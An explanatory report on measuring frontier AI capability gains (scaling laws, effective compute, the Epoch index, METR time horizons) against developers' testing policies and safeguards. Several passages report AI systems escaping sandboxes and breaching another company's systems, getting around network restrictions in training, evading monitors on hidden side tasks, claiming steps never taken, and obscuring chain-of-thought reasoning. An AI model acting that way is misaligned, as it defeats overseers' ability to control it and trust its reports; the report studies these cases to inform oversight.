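# Monitoring Capability Gains in Frontier AI Models and Judging Whether Safety Work Keeps Up

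## What does it mean for AI capabilities to outpace safety work?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them, and each new model can usually do things the last one could not, such as finishing a longer programming job or finding a security flaw in more complicated software. These companies, governments and independent evaluators also do safety work, which means they try to make the models behave as intended and stop people from misusing them. Capabilities outpace safety work when a model gains an ability before the protections that ability requires are ready. To anticipate this, developers and outside evaluators test models during and after training, track the results from one model to the next, and compare the trend with progress on safeguards.

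Capabilities and safety work are hard to compare because they have no common unit. A test score can double, but it is unclear what it would mean to double the security of a data center or research on a model's values. It is easier to compare the date when models will reach a given level of ability with the date when the matching safeguard will work.

### How developers make and test a frontier model

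The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, describes the stages of developing a model. Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images and other data. In pretraining, they feed this data through a neural network, a web of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge that isn't specialized for a particular task. In post-training, developers prepare the base model for use. They may train it further on selected examples or apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results, such as answers that human raters prefer or code that passes an automatic check. They alternate between training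 and testing until the model meets their specification. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through.

Developers next add software that lets the model browse the web, run code or carry out a long plan. They can then deploy the system internally, for their own staff, or externally, for customers. After release, they keep gathering feedback and updating the model.

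Ability can grow at almost any of these points. Since January 2025, according to the same report, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from giving a model more computation when it is used, and less from making models larger. A rule based only on the amount of training computation can therefore miss a large improvement. Developers also do not fully know in advance what a training run will produce. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them (Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*).

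Developers measure what their models can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the leading models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, rose from about 75% in December 2024 to 85% during 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set written by experts from over 100 fields, scores rose from about 5% at the start of 2025 to about 25%. The sizes of these two gains can't be compared directly, because the tests use unrelated scales and scores on GPQA Diamond had less room to rise. Once many models score near the top, a test is saturated and can no longer distinguish between them. A high score can also overstate a model's practical usefulness, since real work is messier than a test.

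### What safety work covers

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of the company's safety goals, sorts the work into four areas. Security means preventing the theft or sabotage of models. Safeguards prevent dangerous use, for instance by blocking requests for help with biological weapons. Alignment means ensuring that models do not cause harm on their own, and policy covers proposals to governments. Oversight, the ability of people to see what a model is doing and stop it, spans these areas. It has become more urgent as AI systems take over parts of AI research. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight that research needs and how much it gets.

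Alignment and oversight depend on each other more than the list suggests. Pachocki divides alignment into getting a model to pursue its assigned goal and getting it to hold to principles such as honesty in situations unlike its training. No satisfactory theory predicts how a model will apply its training in new situations, so developers have to observe what it does. OpenAI's main method is to monitor the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works toward an answer. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less, partly because newer models are much smarter even without written reasoning and partly because they are better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. Safety work can therefore fall behind even if nobody working on it slows down, because growing capability can weaken existing safeguards.

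### Level, rate and lead time

Three quantities get mixed up in discussions of AI progress. The level of capability is what a model can do now. The rate is how fast that level is rising. Lead time is how long remains before the level reaches a point where some safeguard must be in place. A record benchmark score is evidence about the level, but by itself it does not show whether progress is speeding up or how much time is left.

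How fast capabilities grow can determine whether a safeguard is ready in time. Suppose evaluators measure ability by time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. In this invented example, today's model has a horizon of 25 hours. The developer has concluded that a model with a horizon of 100 hours would need a new safeguard, which engineers need nine months to build. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches 100 hours after eight months, and the safeguard is a month late. If it doubles every seven months and nothing else changes, it reaches 100 hours after fourteen months, and the safeguard is ready five months early.

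In general, if ability stands at C, doubles every d months and becomes dangerous at C*, the lead time is d × log₂(C*/C). The same arithmetic gives the latest level at which the engineers can start and still finish in time:

| Doubling time | Growth during the nine months | Time from 25 to 100 hours | Latest level at which to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.4 times | 14 months | 41 hours |
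| 4 months | 4.8 times | 8 months | 21 hours |
| 3 months | 8 times | 6 months | 12.5 hours |

With a four-month doubling time, work has to begin when models are at about a fifth of the worrying level, when they may not look worrying at all. By the same formula, if the true danger point is 50 hours and not 100, the developer loses exactly one doubling time, or four months. An error in the rate changes the whole lead time in proportion, so it does the most damage when the danger point is still far off.

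Four months is a realistic doubling time. The evaluation nonprofit METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR's more recent estimate for the period after 2023 alone is about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Across that interval, the two doublings in the example would take anywhere from seven months to a little over ten. The safeguard takes nine months, so even someone who trusted the trend completely could not tell whether the engineers would be on time.

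Public claims about one of these quantities are often easy to mistake for claims about another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes two such claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, which is a claim about rate. He also fears that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over much of the internet's machinery, which is a claim about lead time. A good index could confirm or refute the first claim. Amodei offers the second as a worry, and it depends both on the speed of progress and on a judgment about how much ability such an attack would take.

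The nine months in the example is also less certain than it looks. Anthropic has set July 1, 2027 as the target for a broad hardening of its security. In the same document, the company says its systems could plausibly fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including AI research teams, as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but if the systems reach that level on the earliest dates, the security hardening would come months later. Schedules can also slip, as when Anthropic moved the first phase of its most ambitious security projects from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on other security goals.

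However, AI is speeding up some safety work. Anthropic built an automated system that looks for ways around the filters protecting its models against biological misuse, and compared it with outsiders paid to do the same. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the system always matched or beat the best human entry, and it took one or two days where the human contest had taken weeks or months. The company met this goal ahead of its January 2027 target. If safeguards in general got faster to build at the rate capabilities grew, safety work would never lose the race in the example. But searching for holes in a filter has a clear test of success, and alignment mostly lacks one. In October 2026, Anthropic retired its alignment goal, which had a target date, while it considers which goals would be most effective. Nobody knows what number should replace the example's nine months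 for alignment work.

### What "real time" can mean

In practice, monitoring capabilities in real time means that developers can check them at four different moments rather than continuously. The earlier they check, the more options they still have.

Developers can test checkpoints during a training run and stop or change the training. In August 2026, OpenAI paused training for two weeks because of a security incident rather than a rise in measured capabilities. Its agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the pause, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said that the new protections took substantial engineering work.

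Between training runs, evaluators can compare a finished model with its predecessors. This is slower, but it shows changes in the rate of capability gains, which can't be measured from a single model.

The next stage is internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. This is monitoring at its most useful, but it requires protections to be running inside the company already. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Fortune that many times they have not been (Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*). Outsiders can see little of this stage,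 and it may be growing in importance. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays Axios reporting that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most capable internal models can be released safely. Some of the debate is about keeping such models for internal use only, which would leave the strongest systems where the public can see the least of them.

After release, a developer can watch for misuse and failures among far more users than any test could imitate. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the company can restrict or withdraw it. If the developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the model, it cannot recall them, which makes the decision just before release especially important. OpenAI faced a small example of capability arriving before the means to control it in September 2026, when it held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety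 systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that gain against unauthorized behavior.

### From the 2023 pause letter to July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of March 22, introduced a wide public to the idea of slowing down to let safety catch up. Its 31,810 signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not act quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make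 systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt." The signatories set the limit by capability and did not base the six months on an estimate of how long the protocols would take.

Amodei thinks the proposal made little sense at the time, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to any significant degree, so there was little misbehavior to study. Pachocki's account partly supports this view, since chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only once models could reason. The objection is weaker against the rest of the letter, because auditing, regulators and the tracking of large computing facilities did not have to wait for better models.

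Companies instead adopted conditional promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first released in September 2023, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had put adequate protections in place. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers agreed to publish safety frameworks, many of which now rest on similar if-then commitments. These commitments depend heavily on measurement, because the required protections take effect only if someone notices that the condition has been met. The field was moving quickly enough that Bengio and colleagues, who lead the international safety report, began issuing updates between its annual editions in 2025.

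By 2026, doubts about acting alone had grown. Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They were worried about the speed of progress, whereas the signatories of 2023 had set a limit on the level of capability.

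That position gives the signers unusual knowledge and an obvious conflict of interest. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to technology companies' long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. It also reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejects a pause on the grounds that China would not join it.

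## When do developers test a model before it is released?

Developers can check a model's abilities at five points before release. They forecast its abilities before the training run, test checkpoints during it, test again after later training, examine a version before their own staff use it, and run the fullest tests just before release. The first check happens before the model exists, and the next three use an unfinished model. From 2023, companies tried to set the timing with fixed rules, such as requiring new tests whenever training computation had grown by a certain factor. Anthropic had some of the most detailed rules of this kind and dropped them in February 2026.

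### Forecasts before a run

The forecast usually starts from the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. At each step the model assigns a probability p to the piece of text that comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

Loss falls in a regular way as computation grows, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that pattern. A common form is L(C) = E + aC^(−b), where C is the training computation and E is the loss that no amount of computation can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Developers estimate E, a and b from small runs. In an invented example, E is 1.7, a is 1, b is 0.05, and C counts multiples of the smallest run. Runs of size 1, 10 and 100 then have losses of 2.70, 2.59 and 2.49, and the formula predicts 2.33 for a run of size 10,000. OpenAI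 reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

Even with a good forecast of the loss, developers can't tell when a model will gain a particular skill. The loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, and any one skill, such as finding security flaws, matters for only a tiny part of that text. The skill could improve sharply and barely change the average.

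Scoring methods can also make steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it finishes the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it finishes 12% of the time, at 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. An evaluator who counted only finished tasks would see almost no success and then a sudden new ability. Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, makes this point about tests that demand an exact answer, and recommends partial credit for correct steps. Partial credit helps with the scoring problem, but some abilities may really appear late in training, after the loss has already improved. Others, including simple arithmetic, can appear in very small models.

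### Effective compute

Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computation used in training and the efficiency of the training methods. Computation alone is a poor measure of how far a new model has moved beyond the last one, because training methods improve too. Under the definition in Anthropic's 2025 policy, effective compute has grown by a factor of K if a pretrained model performs as well on the relevant tasks as a baseline model would if trained with K times as much computation. A developer that uses four times the computation, with methods that are three times as efficient, has 4 × 3 = 12 times the effective compute.

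The invented scaling law shows how a developer could measure this. The baseline is a run of size 1. With the old methods, a run of size 4 would reach a loss of 2.63. If the new methods lower that loss to 2.58, the run matches what the old methods would have needed a run of size 12 to reach. Effective compute has then grown twelvefold, although the company used only four times as much computation.

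The curve is so flat that, in this example, an error of 0.01 in the loss changes the estimate of effective compute by about a quarter. The estimate also depends on what text the developer uses for the comparison, since a new method might help with code more than with biology. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, related to the dangers it was watching for, but it called the right method an open research question and said it might replace the measure altogether.

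### Triggers and safety buffers

Anthropic used effective compute to decide when a model needed a full round of tests, with a time limit as a second trigger:

| Anthropic's policy | When full tests fell due | Allowance for growth before the next tests |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Effective compute up 4 times, or three months | A buffer of 6 times the effective compute |
| October 2024 | Effective compute up 4 times, or six months of improvements after pretraining | Informal forecasts |
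| February 2026 | No numerical trigger | No fixed buffer |

Under the middle version, staff first quickly checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model. If it met neither trigger, no more tests were required, though the executive in charge of the policy could still order them. The full round covered the ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, tests of the skills required, serious attempts to draw out the model's best performance, and a forecast of how much it might improve by the next round. The company wanted to finish the tests and make the decision within about a month.

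The buffer was there because a model keeps improving between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of T, and the developer sets its alarm at T/6. In the worst case, the model is just under the alarm when the developer tests it. The next test comes after a fourfold increase in effective compute, when the model is just under two thirds of T. This test sets off the alarm, and effective compute can still grow by half before the model becomes dangerous. If the developer skips this test and the next model has twelve times the effective compute of the last one tested, it ends up at almost 2T.

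This only works if the developer can say which test result corresponds to T/6. That requires forecasting particular skills, which scaling laws don't do. Anthropic's public log of changes to its policy includes an October 2024 review of how well it had followed the first version (Anthropic, 2026). In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It wrote that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It judged the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

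The same review reported that one round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out basic ways of getting better performance, such as letting the model reason in writing first or taking the best of several attempts. The delay was trivial next to the problem with the buffer, but it happened because the teams wanted more time to improve their attempts to draw out the model's abilities. Anthropic later explained that the three-month interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. It doubled the interval and dropped the fixed buffer in the same revision. That may well have produced better tests, but it also left more time between them, with no explicit margin for what could happen in that time.

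Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could schedule the next tests after less than the usual fourfold growth if a model was only just below a threshold. If the company could not show that a model was safely below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

### Early warnings at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind built its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, around early-warning evaluations. The company defines a "critical capability level" as a level of ability that would pose a severe risk without new protections. It then sets a lower alert threshold on its tests, to flag models that might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. The idea is the same as Anthropic's buffer, and DeepMind also set numerical testing intervals at first. It aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress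 in fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. In its February 2025 revision, the company kept the alerts but promised only to test its most powerful models regularly, along with any model that might show an exceptional jump in capability.

In 2025, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, though it had not reached the critical level. The company responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on protections. An early warning should work this way, but we can't tell from one case whether the company set the threshold far enough below the dangerous level.

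Anthropic also had an early-warning test for AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop AI systems. Under its 2025 policy, it tested whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If the model could not, Anthropic considered that enough evidence that it could not replace a junior researcher, which is a much harder job. An easy test like this takes few resources to run and is convincing as long as models fail it. Once they pass, the developer has to test for the dangerous ability directly.

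OpenAI began with the shortest testing interval of the three. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version ties testing mainly to deployment. It requires tests for every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and for any AI agent for internal use that is a substantial advance. OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold, and can follow them with slower investigations by experts.

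A company may delay a release without proof that the model is dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of a model named Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### Testing more often as a run proceeds

A rule that requires tests at set multiples of effective compute spaces them unevenly within a training run. For example, a run that lasts 100 days on a constant number of chips might end with 12 times the effective compute of the previous model. It would match the previous model's effective compute on day 8 and reach four times that level on day 33, when a full round of tests is due. The next round would be due at 16 times, which the run would never reach. If the tests on the day-33 checkpoint take a month and training continues, the results would arrive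 on about day 63, when the run has almost twice the effective compute of the tested checkpoint.

Hillebrandt proposed in 2023 that developers shorten the interval between tests as a run approaches the level of the last frontier model. Whenever they changed the data or the training method, they would first do a much smaller run and compare the result with earlier models. If the small run beat the previous frontier model, they could expect a large jump from the full run and cancel it. Past 10²² operations, automatic tests would run at exponentially shorter intervals. Training would stop automatically if the results showed a sudden jump or suggested that the model would end up far beyond the frontier. He also wanted to limit every run to 10²⁶ operations, because he thought models past that point might outscore the best humans on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks.

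The proposal addresses a real weakness of the fourfold rule, but it would require more work and computation. Measuring the loss takes little of either, and Hillebrandt noted that some developers already did so during training. Tests of real skills are harder. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining hasn't learned to follow instructions or use tools, so evaluators may have to train a copy further before testing it. Anthropic's first policy set aside 1% of computation for drawing out a model's abilities, and repeating anything like that every few days would take considerable computation. In the 100-day example, the run passes the old frontier on day 8, so the most intensive testing would have to continue for the other 92 days.

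Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 1% chance of showing a jump that isn't there, 100 independent tests have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Hillebrandt suggests statistical corrections for this, but a stricter standard makes real jumps easier to miss. Developers must also either stop the run for each test, which leaves very expensive chips idle, or test a copy while the run continues, which gives results for an earlier version of the model. Anthropic's trouble with a three-month interval suggests that people could not do thorough tests nearly this often. A more practical version would run cheap automatic tests often and use human experts only when those tests show something unusual.

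### Gains after pretraining

Triggers based on compute worked best when most of a model's ability came from pretraining, which is less and less the case. Anthropic's 2025 policy defined effective compute for pretrained models, so two copies of the same pretrained model could have the same effective compute even if one had since learned, through reinforcement learning, to work on its own for hours. Better prompts and software tools can also improve what a model can do without changing the model itself.

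Anthropic used the six-month limit to cover these gains, and said it was counting calendar time because it had no metric for them. Time is a good substitute only if progress is steady. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic illustrates normal progress with a year in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, it grows threefold in six months. If the pace doubles, so that two years of progress happen in one, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months, which exceeds the old sixfold buffer. The figures are only an illustration, but they show that a calendar rule becomes weaker when progress speeds up, which is when developers most need it.

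A model can also improve after the developer finishes testing it. Outsiders find better ways to use it, and a thief could train it further. The 2025 policy therefore required evaluators to test versions without safety training and to allow for techniques that a moderately well-funded group could use. Anthropic admitted that these gains were very difficult to estimate.

Post-training gives developers a new source of evidence because the model is already attempting tasks. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records of Claude Mythos Preview's work during reinforcement learning, before announcing the model in April 2026. An older model summarized the records, and researchers reviewed the summaries at many points in training. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions, and in about 0.01% it succeeded, downloading data that gave it a shortcut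 to the assigned task. These attempts were not part of a scheduled test. They showed that the model could get around the restrictions and would do so, while Anthropic could still change the training.

### Before staff use the model

A new model can do harm before it is public, because a company's own staff give it access to internal code and computers. Anthropic used to let employees work with a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview showed early signs of very strong abilities, so the company added a 24-hour period in which only a small group could test the model and no one could use it in internal tools that let it act on its own.

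During that day, staff from alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen sets of checks. They tried to get the model to steal its own weights, looked for signs that it was deliberately doing badly on tests, and replayed a week of real coding requests. They found no consistent harmful goals, but the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out. Research leaders reviewed the findings and allowed wider internal use, which began on February 24.

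The check missed the most worrying behavior Anthropic saw in this model, which appeared only later, while employees were using it under monitoring. Anthropic said that the worst behavior was rare, so finding it required a very large number of attempts, and that the automated tester struggled to imitate very long tasks convincingly. It also said that a small group used the model for fewer kinds of work than normal and, with only a day, concentrated on the most obvious failures. Anthropic still thought the step was worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models, with a rehearsal on an earlier version. A longer check would probably help with the time pressure, but a small group can't reproduce the variety of a whole company's work.

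### Before release, and the schedule in late 2026

The tests before release are the most complete, partly because some need people and can't run on every checkpoint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a mix of quick and slow tests. Biologists and chemists tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated how useful it was. In another exercise, five biologists, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a defense against an engineered crop disease. Automated tests measured skills such as planning how to obtain a virus.

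The human exercises generally used an earlier version of the model without its safety training, so that refusals would not hide its knowledge. Anthropic considered that version representative. The company had to compromise in some such way because experts need time and the model keeps changing while they work. To avoid depending on a single version, it tests several during training and bases its final judgment on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

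Anthropic describes testing models during training runs, but its policy no longer sets a numerical threshold that requires it. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic replaced the old triggers with a publishing schedule. It now issues a Risk Report, which assesses the danger from all its models together, every three to six months. Under the July version of the policy, it must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. If it concludes that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that conclusion, however long the model has been in use.

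The 2025 frameworks at Google DeepMind and OpenAI leave similar room for judgment. Google DeepMind's uses regular tests and alerts, while OpenAI's ties tests mainly to deployment. OpenAI's handling of its long-running model in 2026 suggests that internal use has also become part of its testing. Flexible schedules make sense when models improve in ways that effective compute doesn't capture, but they make it hard for outsiders to say that a company has tested too late. By contrast, anyone with the dates could see that Anthropic had missed its 2024 deadline by three days.

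Testing on time also does little good if the tests can no longer detect improvement. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic assessed an internal model, called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. The company was less confident in that assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities," according to the report as quoted by Axios.

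## How is the pace of AI progress measured?

No single benchmark lasts long enough to show a trend over many years. The best models usually reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. Evaluators then move to a harder benchmark, and its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Two public measures get around this problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one score, so evaluators can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test. METR's time horizon ranks models by the length of task they can complete. Both measures have risen faster since 2024 than before, but people disagree about how far the speedup extends to work that a computer can't grade.

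### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The method behind the index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, which also paid for the work. It resembles item response theory, a set of statistical techniques that test designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the models take the place of the students and whole benchmarks take the place of the questions. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

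score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The steepness, α_b, controls how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The logistic function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Take an invented benchmark with a steepness of 0.1 and a difficulty of 145:

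| Model's capability | Capability minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5 | 62% |
| 160 | 15 | 82% |
| 190 | 45 | 98.9% |
| 200 | 55 | 99.6% |

The models at 150 and 160 are 10 points apart, as are the models at 190 and 200, but the benchmark separates the weaker pair by about 20 percentage points and the stronger pair by only 0.7. On a test of 1,000 questions, 0.7 percentage points is seven answers, a gap that a few mistakes in the answer key could hide. Evaluators need a harder test to tell the two stronger models apart. On a benchmark with the same steepness and a difficulty of 195, those models would have expected scores of 38% and 62%.

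Evaluators also learn little about a model from a benchmark that is far too hard for it. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 and much better models would all score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The same model can also score very differently on two tests. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini, at a medium setting and with an index score of 142, got 78% on a mock mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath.

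The index can compare models that have no test in common because other models have taken both tests. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a steepness of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easy one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 82% on the easy one, which puts it 15 points above A, and 38% on the hard one, which puts it 5 points below the hard benchmark's difficulty. The hard benchmark is therefore 20 points more difficult than the easy one. If model C scores 73% on the hard benchmark, it is 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty and 30 points above A, although A and C never took the same test.

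Nobody knows the steepness in advance either, so a computer estimates every capability, difficulty and steepness together by making the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out any model with three scores or fewer. They gave the computer no release dates or figures for training computation, so the method doesn't assume that capability rises steadily over time.

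The scale is arbitrary, because adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling both and halving the steepness. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score is meaningful only in comparison with others, such as through the gap between two models or a change in how fast the best score rises. Because all the values are fitted together, an old model's score can shift slightly when new results are added.

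### Where the index can mislead

A single number can't show that a model is strong in one area and weak in another. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. They took this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were optimizing for different things. A company could make a real advance in one field without its index score changing much.

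The choice of benchmarks also affects the measurement. If Epoch split one benchmark into two similar halves, that benchmark would count about twice as much, even though the split added no new information. Developers can train their models to do well on popular tests and choose which results to publish. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, which reduces the effect of selective reporting but doesn't address training to the test.

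The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also hard to estimate, because most models score close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues think the estimates are probably too high. These benchmarks are the ones that separate frontier models, so the highest scores on the index depend on its least certain estimates.

Small gaps between models' scores often don't show which model is more capable. In a table that Epoch AI compiled in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with a score of 154 (confidence interval 151.5 to 158.4). GPT-5.2 scored 152 (149 to 157) and could easily have been the better model. In November 2026, Epoch switched to a Bayesian method, which gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated a 72% chance that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it was more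 capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The switch changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon because benchmark scores reveal little about what a model can do in practice. "This model can complete a two-hour task about half the time" is easier to understand than "this model scores 142." But the time horizon is a narrower measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that Epoch can combine many kinds of benchmark because it doesn't tie its index to anything outside them.

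METR first measures how long each task takes people. Its current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each scored by a program. METR pays skilled professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the models. A typical task gets about four human attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, so if one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, compared with two and a half under an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

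METR then connects a model to software that lets it use tools and runs it six times on each task. Staff look for runs in which the model got a passing mark by cheating, and for runs in which it didn't have enough computation to finish. To summarize the results, they fit a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds and t is the time the task takes a human. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which falls by β each time the task's length doubles. METR estimates α and β for each model.

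At a success rate of 50%, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80%, the odds are four to one and their logarithm is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β). If α is 2.4, β is 0.6 and t is in hours, the 50% horizon is 2⁴, or 16 hours, and the 80% horizon is 3.2 hours. A model with these values would complete about 65% of eight-hour tasks and 35% of 32-hour tasks.

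The gap can be even larger in real models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%. Metavert considers the 80% figure more useful for deciding how much work to give a model without checking the results. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

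A 50% success rate might be enough for someone trying to misuse a model. Ten independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one success 99.9% of the time, but attempts at the same task aren't independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would have helped only with the tasks that had mixed results.

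"Time horizon" describes how difficult a task is, not, as the name might suggest, how long a model works on it. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. The human times come from people who have never seen the project, so a two-hour task takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, while someone who knew the code could be much quicker. In a thousand-hour task, later work has to depend on earlier work, as when each fix to a large program exposes another fault, so solving a thousand separate one-hour problems does not count.

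### Models that outgrow the tasks

The method works poorly once a model can do almost everything in the suite. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When it added the model to its public chart in May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Todd puts the longest task in the suite at 30 hours, so the upper part of the interval covers tasks longer than any METR had given a model. The interval spans 2.7 doublings, or almost a year of progress at a doubling time of 129 days.

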